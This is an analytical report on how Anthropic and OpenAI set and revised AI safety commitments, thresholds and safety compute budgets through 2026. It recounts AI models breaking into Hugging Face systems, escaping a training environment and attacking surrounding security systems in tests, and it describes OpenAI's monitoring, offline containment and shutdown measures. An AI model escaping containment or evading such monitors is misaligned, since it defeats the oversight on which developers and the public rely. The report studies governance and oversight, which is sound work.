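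Aspiration theory predicts that a company will raise its goals after success, but Anthropic's record supports this only weakly. Anthropic completed six goals and replaced two of them with new dated goals. These were harder because they required results from security projects that Anthropic had previously only had to start. It also set two new policy goals, but it can meet the one on the pace of AI development by publishing an explanation of why it decided against a proposal, so it can hardly fail that one. The broad security goal expanded because Anthropic was building its own data centres, not because it had finished the earlier work.

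Anthropic may still replace the goals it finished in October. It argued that other internal processes would maintain pressure on data retention. Six completed goals are too few to measure how success affects ambition, and a company that chooses which goals to publish can achieve a high success rate by choosing easy ones. The filter goal doesn't seem to have been an easy one, since Anthropic was only moderately confident of reaching it.

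Anthropic thought AI might dramatically accelerate research as soon as early 2027, and expected to have met most of its goals by then. It announced that it had met the threshold in November 2026, when it had not yet met its goals for recording its AI development and automatically investigating attacks. A company can meet every date on its roadmap and still be unprepared if the danger arrives earlier than expected.

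### The release pause of November 2026

On 30 November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that Amodei announced the pause in an essay. The stated aim was for safety and security measures to keep up with development.

A pause on general release is much narrower than the pause Anthropic promised in 2023, which could also stop training. A release pause alone doesn't prevent the company from training stronger models or using them for research. In August, for example, Anthropic had no plans to release a model it called Model 2, which seemed stronger than its best public one. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company was not slowing development broadly. The threshold Anthropic met in November concerns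 AI that speeds up research inside the company, and withholding a model from customers does little to address that. It does more to limit misuse by outsiders, and it may slow rivals who would learn from the new model.

The pause's stated purpose implies that it should end once safeguards have caught up, but "keeping up" is not measurable. Under the old policy, a pause would have ended when Anthropic had put particular safeguards in place, so outsiders had some idea of what to look for. Without such a test, they will find it hard to tell whether Anthropic resumes releases because its models are safer or because waiting has become too expensive.

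The pause came nine months after Anthropic dropped its pause commitment. When it dropped the commitment, an executive said that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead", Semafor reported. Anthropic had noted in version 3.1 that it could still pause whenever it saw fit, and defenders of discretion can reasonably say that it then did so. The old rule might not have required this pause, because it applied when safeguards for listed abilities were missing, and Anthropic's stated worry was the overall pace of development.

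Under Kydland and Prescott's argument, a policymaker with discretion can still do the right thing. A company will pause without a rule if it puts enough value on avoiding the danger. Anthropic's decision could mean that it now saw the danger as greater, or that it was far enough ahead to lose less from a delay.

Because Anthropic kept discretion over when to pause, no rival could count on it to stop at a given point between February and November, so no rival had a reason to slow down in return. Governments could not plan around a pause either. Anthropic gave up that predictability in exchange for the freedom to choose the time and scope of a pause, and it is equally free to end one. It will lose more by waiting each time a rival releases a stronger model, so the length of the pause after such a release will be better evidence of how much Anthropic is willing to give up than the announcement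 of the pause.

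## Company documents: OpenAI's thresholds, from first draft to rewriting

OpenAI published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and a full version in April 2025. In August 2026 it said it was rewriting the document. By then it had slowed work on Astra, its next major model, because Astra might have reached the framework's highest level of danger. In April 2025 OpenAI had believed that none of its models was yet capable enough to pose a severe risk, even without safeguards, but it could no longer say that when it began the rewrite.

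### The rules before and after April 2025

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) graded each danger at four levels, and OpenAI kept only the top two in 2025.

| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Levels | Low, medium, high, critical | High, Critical |
| Dangers with thresholds | Cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; autonomy | Cybersecurity; biological and chemical weapons; AI self-improvement |
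| OpenAI may release a model if | It scores medium or lower with safeguards | It is below High, or safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
| OpenAI may develop it further if | It scores high or lower with safeguards | It is below Critical, or safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk during development too |
| How OpenAI judges safeguards | Repeats the danger tests with safeguards on | Assesses each safeguard separately |
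| When it tests | Before, during and after training, including whenever effective compute more than doubles | Before release, and during development if forecasts justify it |
| Outside checks | Independent audits of the test results | Outside tests if OpenAI thinks a model warrants them and good testers are available |
| Effect of rivals' conduct | None | Part of the judgement on safeguards, and grounds for lowering them |

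The new release rule is less of a loosening than it appears, because the 2023 rule also let OpenAI release a model with high-level abilities if safeguards brought its score down to medium. OpenAI said in 2025 that it had dropped the lower levels because they played no part in its work. The old release rule did name the medium level, but "medium or lower" only meant "below high", and the high threshold remains.

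More importantly, OpenAI has changed how it decides whether safeguards are good enough. It had planned to run each danger test without safeguards and then with them, and to go by the second score. It now calls that approach "flawed". One likely problem is that a model trained to refuse will fail a biology test by refusing, which reveals little about what a determined attacker could get out of it.

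Under the 2025 rules, staff list the ways a model could cause severe harm, choose safeguards for each, and decide how to measure the safeguards and what result counts as a pass. For misuse, they might argue that users can't get dangerous help, that monitors will catch an attacker before much harm is done, or that only trustworthy people have access. One strong argument can be enough. The Safety Advisory Group then judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, considering the model's abilities, the harm they could do, how well the safeguards work and how much risk other companies' models already pose. OpenAI gives no figure for that standard and describes its long list of possible safeguards as illustrative.

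This is a more sensible approach to safeguards, but it constrains OpenAI less. Under the old rules, a high score with safeguards on would have blocked a release. The leadership could have objected, but only by disputing a specific score.

### Thresholds that moved in both directions

The rewording of the Critical level made one threshold easier to reach and others harder.

| Danger | Critical in 2023 | Critical in 2025 |
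|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in all software projects, without human help | Does so in many well-protected critical systems |
| Biological weapons | Helps an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, helps anyone make a known weapon, or completes the whole process without people | Only the first and last of these |
| AI research | Does AI research on its own, for example by finding and checking a way to double computing efficiency | Outperforms human research scientists, or produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |
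| Independent survival | Makes a living and copies itself with little instruction, or steals its own weights | No threshold |

Under the old cybersecurity wording, a model that could break into almost everything would have stayed below this part of the threshold if it failed against a few programs. OpenAI's later finding about Astra relies on the new wording, which refers to "many" systems. Under the old wording, the company could have argued that Astra had not met that part of the definition. The revision made this part of the threshold easier to meet, which a company that only wanted convenient thresholds would not have done.

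By contrast, the AI research threshold loosened considerably. In 2023, a model that found a large efficiency gain by itself would have been Critical. Now the Critical threshold requires either repeated advances comparable to the step from OpenAI's o1 model to its o3 model, each completed in about four weeks, or a research agent better than any human. The biological threshold also loosened. A model that helps people without scientific training make a known weapon used to be Critical but is now only High, so OpenAI can keep developing it with High-level security in place.

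OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) removed persuasion from the thresholds and left it to the company's rules for model behaviour, its restrictions on political campaigning and its investigations of misuse. OpenAI's first worked example in 2023 had been a model with high persuasive ability. In that example, the company held back the model until it had safeguards, and tightened security to keep foreign disinformation groups from stealing it. OpenAI argued in 2025 that persuasion needs solutions across society and doesn't fit the framework's definition of severe harm, which is thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That argument fairly describes how persuasion usually does harm, but none of the replacements commits OpenAI to hold back a model that is too persuasive.

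Legal requirements have since led OpenAI to address part of the subject again. OpenAI (2026) announced that its Frontier Governance Framework, written to meet those requirements, would cover harmful manipulation and loss of control.

OpenAI reclassified nuclear and radiological weapons and self-copying models as "research categories", which it studies without setting thresholds. It said that nuclear work depends on classified information and scarce materials, and that it did not understand self-copying well enough. OpenAI now sets thresholds only for dangers that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to undo. It is reasonable to require that a danger be measurable, because a threshold nobody can test for is of little use, but this leaves the dangers people understand least without thresholds.

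OpenAI also weakened some of its testing promises. In 2023 it said it would test versions of a model tuned for the particular misuse. Since 2025 it has promised to test a version that rarely refuses, but it mentions tuning only as an example of what it might do if it were going to publish the weights. Customers who can't retrain the model are less dangerous than those who can, but a thief could retrain it, and the same framework treats theft as a serious risk. OpenAI's list of changes describes the new wording as "more detail", so by Zhu's standard this looks like a silent weakening. OpenAI also dropped the monthly risk reports to its board without mentioning it. It did disclose that it was giving less priority to its yearly safety drills, in which staff would have practised for an emergency.

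In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, his review of the 2023 draft, Mowshowitz was glad the document existed and found it better than he expected. But he thought the Critical thresholds and the High threshold for autonomy were too high, and he warned that everything depended on OpenAI honouring the spirit of the rules and not gaming the measurements. The 2025 version partly answers his objection to the thresholds on cyberattacks but strengthens it on AI research. It also gives OpenAI more room for judgement, which strengthens his warning.

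OpenAI said it revised the rules partly because it was releasing models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and needed automated tests that could keep up. It also said it had learned from its own testing and from other companies. It credited Anthropic for the idea of separate reports on abilities and safeguards, and Meta for some of its criteria. In June 2025, two months after the revision, OpenAI said its models were approaching the High threshold for biology. It had already written in April that it was "on the cusp" of such systems, so it knew when it changed the rules that they would soon matter.

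### The adjustment clause

The 2025 framework also allowed OpenAI to lower its own safeguards because of what a rival had done. The clause applies if another developer releases a model with High or Critical abilities without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. OpenAI must then meet four conditions:

1. It has rigorously confirmed that this has happened.
2. It judges that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
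3. It publicly acknowledges the change.
4. It keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's and shares information to support that claim.

The argument for such a clause is that safeguards have drawbacks, and they achieve less once attackers can get the same help from an unguarded model. OpenAI's filter would then mostly inconvenience its own customers. OpenAI was also more open about adding the clause than Anthropic had been about its own, since OpenAI listed it among the main changes.

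In the Cyert and March rule, rivals' results always carry some weight and can raise or lower the target. Suppose OpenAI requires safeguards of strength 10 on some scale and achieves 10, and a rival releases a similar model with safeguards of strength 4. With the weights from the earlier example (0.5 for the old target, 0.3 for the company's own results and 0.2 for rivals' results), the next target would be 8.8. Under the clause, OpenAI could stay at 10 or drop in a single step to anything above 4, as long as overall risk hardly rose. If the rival's safeguards were at 12 instead, the rule would raise the target to 10.4, while the clause would leave it at 10.

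So most of the time the clause gives rivals no weight, but one bad release could give them a great deal, and only toward weaker safeguards. The clause doesn't require OpenAI to restore its safeguards if the rival improves. However, the fourth condition stops OpenAI from sinking all the way to the rival's level, which the responsive company in the earlier example eventually did.

The second condition is the weakest. Suppose attackers using a rival's model already create a 2% chance of catastrophe each year, and weaker safeguards at OpenAI would raise it to 2.1%. OpenAI could honestly call the increase small. If four more companies reasoned the same way, the chance would reach 2.5%, though each could say it had made no meaningful difference. OpenAI avoids this problem when it measures abilities, because it compares a model with the tools available in 2021, but it judges safeguards against the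 existing risk, which changes with what other companies do.

There is no public sign that OpenAI has ever used the clause, and it would have to announce any use. In its statements about Astra, when it was probably most tempted to use the clause, OpenAI defended the release by citing the strength of its own safeguards and didn't mention a rival's. Even without using the clause, though, OpenAI could accept weaker safeguards because of a rival's careless release. The Safety Advisory Group already considers the risk from other companies' models whenever it judges whether safeguards are sufficient, and OpenAI doesn't have to announce that.

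### August 2026: a model that might be Critical

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had Critical cyber abilities. It had reached that conclusion the night before, after a few days of internal tests. Some weeks earlier, during testing, another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data.

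If a model was Critical, the framework required OpenAI to "halt further development" until it had specified what safeguards and security would be good enough at that level. OpenAI had published no such specification. It had also written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical, but it had not done so.

On the strictest reading of its framework, OpenAI should have stopped all work on Astra until it had set the standard. Instead it paused only the Astra work that didn't yet meet stricter security controls. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the company as slowing development "as required" by the framework, but the framework doesn't call for slowing at Critical. OpenAI has two defences. It had not yet concluded that Astra was Critical, only that it might be. And the framework requires it to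 specify a standard, not publish one, so it may have had an unpublished one. The first defence is weaker, because the framework also calls for extra safeguards on models that OpenAI only forecasts will become Critical.

OpenAI described almost exactly this situation in its second worked example in 2023. In the example, staff forecast that a model will become Critical in cybersecurity within six months. The company stops training until safeguards reduce the risk, and if it can find qualified outside auditors, they confirm the result before training resumes. In reality, OpenAI had days of warning instead of months, the model already existed, and parts of the work never stopped. OpenAI did say it would let government agencies and safety organisations test Astra. An orderly halt requires a forecast, and the yearly drills might have revealed that OpenAI didn't have one.

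OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, gave more detail about what had stopped. This was mostly reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for succeeding.

| What OpenAI paused | How long |
|---|---|
| Research runs in which its strongest models could execute code or reach the internet | Immediately after the Hugging Face breach, then restored case by case |
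| Reinforcement learning on the newest models meant for release | Two weeks |
| Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning | Until 28 August |
| Astra and other cyber work below the new security standard | Until each piece of work met the standard |

Alongside the pauses, OpenAI introduced closer monitoring. Simple detectors check the model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI aims to raise an alarm within 30 minutes. If staff can't show within another 30 minutes that one of the most serious alarms is false, they are expected to stop the work. This puts the burden of proof on continuing, whereas in launch decisions it usually falls on stopping. OpenAI requires this monitoring for reinforcement learning and for tests with tools on models at least as capable as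 Sol, its strongest model before Astra. It estimates that the monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as the work being monitored.

Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that nobody had been monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. Under a rule that sets the level of monitoring by a model's expected abilities, a company will monitor too little when it underestimates the model.

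### Why OpenAI decided to rewrite the framework

On 28 May, OpenAI called the Preparedness Framework the "foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. Less than twelve weeks later, it said it needed something broader. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reports that most of the framework dated from 2023 and that models were now approaching or reaching levels that were imaginary when OpenAI wrote it. The company said its new measures were not simply a reaction to the breach.

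The breach had nevertheless exposed a gap in the rules, which dealt mainly with what OpenAI must do before releasing a model. For a model at the High level in cybersecurity, the rules required protection against theft during development, but they required safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour only before large-scale use by staff. OpenAI later concluded that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the breach, but those safeguards weren't running in the research setting where the model did its damage.

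OpenAI had anticipated this in 2025, when it wrote that models able to get around its isolation and monitoring could undermine its ability to control every other risk. It gave that risk as a reason for the High cybersecurity threshold, but didn't extend the matching safeguards to ordinary research and testing.

### The terms of Astra's release

On 1 September, 25 days after the first warning, OpenAI judged that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were sufficient for release. The evidence that Astra was Critical was strong. It scored 100% on a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that the model might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra did far better than Sol on the new test and also found two previously unknown flaws. When experts had it attack a well-protected browser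 and operating system, it broke through both.

The case for the safeguards is harder to assess. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for Sol. That still leaves about one attempt in twelve for the filters and monitors to catch. In another test, OpenAI gave models extremely hard hacking tasks and an opportunity to attack the surrounding security systems instead. Sol did so in 56% of runs and Astra in none. This is a large improvement in the behaviour that led to the breach, but OpenAI built the test with that breach in mind, and a new model could misbehave differently.

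OpenAI didn't say what result would have been too low, so nobody outside the company can tell whether Astra passed easily, narrowly, or only because OpenAI set the standard after seeing the results. Under the 2023 rules, safeguards would have had to bring Astra's score from critical down to medium. That might have been possible, since OpenAI counted restricting a model to trusted users as a safeguard, but the company would have had to give the model a specific score, at least internally.

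The terms of release did follow that idea. Most users would get Astra without its most advanced hacking abilities. A small group of testers would get those first, followed by members of Daybreak Blue, a programme for people who defend computer systems. OpenAI applied stricter refusals to accounts it considered risky, and kept monitoring the model for unauthorised actions after release. It warned customers that the checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. Its willingness to accept those interruptions in its main product suggests that it took the safeguards seriously.

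### The second pause and the November rules

OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August, but within a month it paused training again. The new pause covered the company's most powerful models. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) links it to an internal research model that got out of a restricted training environment on 20 September.

In September, OpenAI went further than its framework required. When the company finds that a safeguard isn't working, the framework requires it only to check the evidence and review whether its safeguards are still sufficient. OpenAI had arguably fallen short of those requirements in August.

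On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document why a major run of reinforcement learning is safe before continuing it. Ideally, the document would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called this an "aspirational north star" and admitted that such arguments would be less rigorous for AI, because each new level of ability brings behaviour nobody has studied. It said it was working on a framework to turn these practices into rules.

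In October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described how the company had moved training and testing into an offline environment and had its strongest models look for ways out. On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set rules for the research, staff use and public release stages. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, says that training now runs without an internet connection, that work stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, and that OpenAI can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

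The old thresholds take effect when a test finds a dangerous ability, so they fail if the test comes late or the testers underestimate the model. Under the new rules, an offline environment protects against a model even if nobody has measured its abilities yet. The new rules are also easier to check, because an inspector can time a shutdown but must judge whether a risk is "sufficiently minimized". They are less help in deciding when a model is too dangerous to build or release at all, which is the purpose of thresholds.

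OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a new Preparedness Framework yet. Its *Safety* page lists none among the posts from 7 October to 9 November, and the November rules describe safeguards by stage without replacing the definitions of High and Critical. The April 2025 thresholds therefore seem to remain in force, more than three months after the company said they needed to evolve. Until a new version appears, nobody can compare the wording before and after Astra, which would be the clearest test of whether OpenAI changed the threshold to fit the model.

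### Whether the standard rose, and why

OpenAI made its standard for training and testing models much stricter in 2026. It now monitors work it used to leave unwatched, keeps its strongest models offline during training and has accepted what it calls "great cost and delays" to its research. But it has been less strict about what it may do with a Critical model than it said it would be in 2025, when Critical meant stopping until OpenAI had worked out what would be safe enough. In practice, OpenAI slowed down only partly, used a standard that outsiders couldn't see, and judged within a month that Astra met it. That judgement may have been right, but the next time OpenAI reaches a Critical threshold, its staff and rivals will expect a delay of weeks rather than an indefinite halt.

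The incidents seem to have been the strongest influence. OpenAI stopped some research immediately after the breach, before it had any results on Astra's level, and the September pause followed an escape rather than a test score. As problemistic search predicts, the changes also became more drastic as remedies failed, going from more isolation and monitoring in August to a fully offline environment after September.

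The threshold also had an effect, though. OpenAI restricted work on Astra within a day of concluding that it might be Critical, even though Astra played no part in the breach and had harmed nobody. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests this may be the first public case of a leading company slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns. OpenAI had also strengthened its safeguards in June 2025, when its models approached the High level in biology, and it cites no incident as the reason. It is likely that the threshold determined which model OpenAI slowed and gave it a reason to tell the public, and that the breach made it willing to accept the delay.

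Competitive pressure is the hardest influence to detect. OpenAI didn't cite rivals as a reason for pausing or use a rival's conduct to excuse the release. Competition could still have affected how quickly the company decided that Astra was safe enough, but an outsider would need the Safety Advisory Group's papers to find out. In a September policy proposal, OpenAI said it would prefer an international agreement on when development should slow or stop.

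## Spending figures: what was pledged, what was measured and what it might buy

OpenAI's safety frameworks set no spending target. But in July 2023, five months before the first framework, the company pledged 20% of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to aligning AI far more capable than people, as Gan notes. It also set up a team called Superalignment, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how people could control such systems.

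### A fifth of what OpenAI had in 2023

In July 2023, OpenAI pledged a fifth of its compute "to date". That presumably included chips it had ordered but not received, but it excluded anything bought later. OpenAI doesn't publish its total compute. *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, by Emberson for the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the world's capacity has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022. If OpenAI's compute grew at the same rate and it set aside the promised fifth without adding to it, the amount set aside would be a shrinking share of the total.

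| July | Total compute (2023 = 1) | Promised compute as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 | 20% |
| 2024 | 3.3 | 6.1% |
| 2025 | 10.9 | 1.8% |
| 2026 | 35.9 | 0.6% |
| 2027 | 118.6 | 0.2% |

Over the four years, the promised chips would do about 0.8% of OpenAI's computing. The real share would probably be lower, since Epoch AI's estimates suggest that OpenAI's compute grew faster than the world's in at least 2025. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's share of the world's working AI compute at 10% to 15% at the end of that year, and lower a year earlier. OpenAI could have kept its promise in full while using nearly all its new compute for other things.

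OpenAI apparently didn't keep the pledge even in that form. In May 2024 Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips and that the team's compute had never come close to 20%. Leike resigned that month and wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI closed the team and moved its work into other research groups. The shortfall after ten months was not strictly a breach, because OpenAI had three years left to deliver and hadn't said in the pledge how evenly it would spread the compute, but closing the team meant that it couldn't receive the rest.

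In August 2024 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, restated the pledge. He wrote that OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to "safety efforts across the entire company", and presented this as what it had said the previous July. Read literally, it was a different promise, because the 20% now seemed to apply to OpenAI's current compute, which would have more than tripled since July 2023 if it had grown at the world's rate. But that compute could now go to any safety work, including filters and monitoring for products already in use, much of which OpenAI would have needed anyway. Without a definition of "safety efforts", outsiders can't tell whether the promise became harder or easier to keep.

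Bengio and colleagues (2024), whom Gan cites, ask for more, with at least a third of AI research and development budgets going to safety and ethical use. A budget includes salaries, so a company with many safety researchers but few chips for them could meet the one-third target and still miss a 20% compute target.

### Anthropic's week in July

Anthropic published a measurement rather than a promise on 17 September 2026, days after Amodei called for slower development. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed tracking three things: how much AI research AI itself does, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company divides its compute. Anthropic describes compute as "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research (Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). An auditor can measure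 chips and hours much more easily than effort or intentions.

Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6% of its AI research compute between 13 and 20 July. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic called this estimate conservative because it left out the compute that runs its safety classifiers, as well as work that makes models both safer and more capable.

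Reports disagree about what a second figure, 12%, measures. IT之家 describes it as safety's share of the compute used for research that AI carries out. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* describes it as AI-driven research's share of all research compute. The figure measures safety work only under the first reading, which would mean that safety's share of compute was twice as large in AI-driven research as in Anthropic's research overall.

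Anthropic also argued that the compute share is a poor measure of total safety effort because safety research generally needs much less compute than training a leading model. When Anthropic monitors its own AI agents, for example, automated systems flag about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks and pass the 50 or so most urgent to people. These reviewers may be the most valuable part of the system, but their salaries don't count as compute. The argument is reasonable, though it would also be convenient for a company with a low share. Anthropic could test it by publishing staff numbers or salaries alongside the compute figures.

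Gan calculates from the paperwork for Anthropic's share offering that paying customers accounted for at most 27% to 38% of the company's compute spending. If everything else was research, and the July week was typical, safety research took roughly 4% of all compute. The true figure would be lower if much of the rest went to free users or internal tools. The estimate also combines figures in dollars and chip time from different periods, so only its order of magnitude is reliable.

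In the same filing, Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool" that it can direct to research, customers or internal use. It says demand has historically exceeded its supply, and that it buys most of its compute through multi-year commitments made well in advance. This complicates Cyert and March's idea that companies fund projects such as safety research from slack in good times. A company can have plenty of money but no spare chips, because it ordered this year's chips long ago and customers want all of them. Good financial results might therefore let it raise a safety team's salaries immediately but give the team more compute only much later.

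Other developers disclose even less. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes estimates of the compute that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta's main AI lab and SpaceXAI use for research and for running models. These estimates could serve as the total when calculating the share of compute spent on safety, but they don't provide a public figure for safety compute. They also differ from the compute each developer owns, since some developers mainly rent. A pledge based on "our computing power" could therefore refer to the compute a developer uses or the compute it owns.

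### Why the percentages can't be compared

*OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the monitoring OpenAI introduced after the Hugging Face breach adds about 20% to the compute cost of the work it covers. This figure is unrelated to the 20% in OpenAI's 2023 pledge. The monitoring covers only the riskiest work, and it accounts for about 17% (20/120) of the combined cost of that work and its monitoring. OpenAI said it would not bill customers for the monitoring.

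A hypothetical company has 1,000 units of compute and uses 450 to serve customers and 550 for research. Its compute has grown 3.3-fold each year, so three years ago it had about 28 units. It monitors research that uses 100 units.

| Promise or measurement | What the percentage applies to | Units for safety | Share of all compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of compute secured three years ago | 28 | 5.6 | 0.6% |
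| 20% overhead on monitored work | 100 | 20 | 2.0% |
| 6% of research compute | 550 | 33 | 3.3% |
| A third of the research budget, if all of it bought compute | 550 | 183 | 18.3% |

In absolute terms, the 6% figure is nearly six times as large as the old 20% pledge. If the company extended its monitoring to 300 units of research, the overhead would rise to 60 units and exceed the 6% figure, even with the percentages unchanged.

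Safety spending also buys different things. Research into why models deceive people may help with every later model, while monitoring protects the training run under way and the company has to pay for it again on the next run. A company that doubled its monitoring and halved its research could report the same combined total while learning much less.

### Telling safety research from capability research

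Suppose the same company spends another 60 units training a model to detect and report its own mistakes. The model becomes safer because it hides fewer failures. It also gets better at programming, so more customers will pay for it. Anthropic's counting rule excludes these 60 units from safety research, so the share stays at 6%. A company that counted them would report 93 units out of 550, or 17%.

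Both answers are honest, so a target needs a rule for what counts. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, point out that counting everything an AI company does as capability work would be simple and impossible to game. They reject this definition because they want companies that slow down to be able to use the freed compute for safety. They therefore exempt some narrow safety work, but recommend erring towards "capabilities" in doubtful cases. For a limit on capability research, mistaking harmless work for capability work does less damage than the opposite mistake. They also suggest ignoring doubtful work that uses little compute. This makes sense for such a limit, but the accounts will then show little of the low-compute work, which may include much of the best safety research.

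*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a way for AI companies to account for how they use their compute. A company would log every job on its chips, including who ran it and on what data. People and AI classifiers would then sort the jobs, counting anything that improves capabilities even slightly as capability research. The company would publish the share of compute in each category, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check the figures. In an invented example, 64% of compute goes to capability research, 4% to other research and 4% to classifiers that guard against misuse. If all of the other research is about safety, counting the misuse classifiers as safety spending would double the safety share from 4% to 8%.

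The company would also describe about 30 of its non-capability projects, chosen at random in proportion to the compute they use. If a fifth of the compute under that label went to capability research, the chance that the sample would include no mislabelled projects is 0.8^30, or about 0.1%. This check works only if the descriptions are honest and detailed enough for readers to recognise the mislabelled projects.

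Dean and Larsen don't think their basic method could withstand a company determined to cheat, but they estimate that additional measures could limit the error to about 6%. That might be tolerable for a rule that capability research may use no more than 15% or 20% of compute, but useless for measuring a safety share. If the 6% refers to all compute, the error would be larger than all of Anthropic's measured safety research. Auditors may therefore be able to verify that a company has slowed down long before they can verify that it spends 5% rather than 3% on safety.

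That is one reason to set targets for capability research instead. In a blog post introducing the proposal, Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. They think this would most likely not be enough to prevent AI from taking over, and want governments to use the year to agree on more durable measures.

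### Who should pay for extra safety compute

Gan models a lab that divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers, with initial shares of 50%, 5% and 45%. Any extra compute for safety must come from capability research or customers. As in Gan's model of competing labs, the lab takes 18 months at full speed to reach AI that surpasses human scientists, with a 75% chance of catastrophe on the way. A regulator wants to lower that chance without taking too much compute from customers or delaying any stage by more than 12 months, because a longer delay might let a rival overtake the lab.

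Capability research has diminishing returns to compute, with speed proportional to the square root of its compute. If the lab halves research's share of its compute to 25%, research at any given stage and date is about 71% as fast as before. The lab then finishes in month 22.1 instead of month 18. The delay is fairly short because the lab's total compute keeps doubling every six months.

Safety knowledge grows in proportion to

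½ + ½ × √(safety share / 5%).

The first half is what the lab would learn without dedicated compute, for example by studying how people use its products. Raising the safety share from 5% to 10% speeds up learning by only about a fifth. Each gain in knowledge lowers all later danger by some proportion, so knowledge gained early reduces more of the total danger.

Suppose the regulator lets customers lose 11.5% of the services they would have received during the 18 months. If all the extra safety compute is taken from customers at a constant rate, their share of compute falls from 45% to about 35% and the safety share rises to about 15%. Nearly tripling safety compute makes safety knowledge grow only 36% faster. The lab can do better by using more of the safety compute early, when the resulting knowledge will help for longest and the compute is worth least to customers. With this front-loading,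 the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%. Letting the lab cut capability research as well lowers the chance by less than one more percentage point, under the best rule Gan tested.

Whether compute for extra safety work should come from customers or capability research depends on how much compute customers will get once the lab finishes and capability research stops. Taking a unit of compute from research removes 25% more danger than taking it from customers, because slower research also gives safety knowledge more time to build up. But customers then wait longer for better models and for the compute that research will no longer need. If customers can use all of that compute, danger falls by 0.084 for each unit of service they lose when the safety compute comes from them, and by 0.062 when it comes from research. If they can use none of it, they lose less by waiting, and the figure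 for research rises to 0.111. The extra safety compute should come from customers if they would get more than 63.5% of compute after the finish. Below that share, capability research should contribute too.

If capability research starts with more than about 64% of compute, it becomes the cheaper source even when customers can use everything it frees. Anthropic's filing may put research above that threshold. Gan notes that at least 73% of the company's compute spending went to something other than paying customers, and concludes that research should contribute. But that 73% also includes free users, staff tools and safety work. If those took ten of the 73 percentage points, capability research would have 63% and would no longer be the cheaper source.

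### What the model takes for granted

Gan assumes the 75%, the 18 months and the starting shares, which are 5% of all compute for safety and 50% for capability research. Safety therefore starts with about 9% of research compute, about one and a half times the share Anthropic measured under its stricter definition.

The fall to 51% depends most on how effective safety research is assumed to be. Gan set this effectiveness so that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the risk from 75% to 40%, but no experiment has shown that a year of safety research achieves anything close to that reduction. The model also assumes that safety knowledge never goes out of date as AI becomes more capable, and that the danger ends when the lab finishes. Gan relaxes some of these assumptions in other versions of the model.

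The same policy cuts the total hazard, which is the sum of the danger from each month, by about half whether full speed carries a 75% or a 25% chance of catastrophe. In the 25% case, the chance falls to 14%. The funding threshold also stays the same. So a reader who finds 75% absurdly high can still use the model to compare ways of paying for safety, but only if they accept its assumption about how much safety research achieves.

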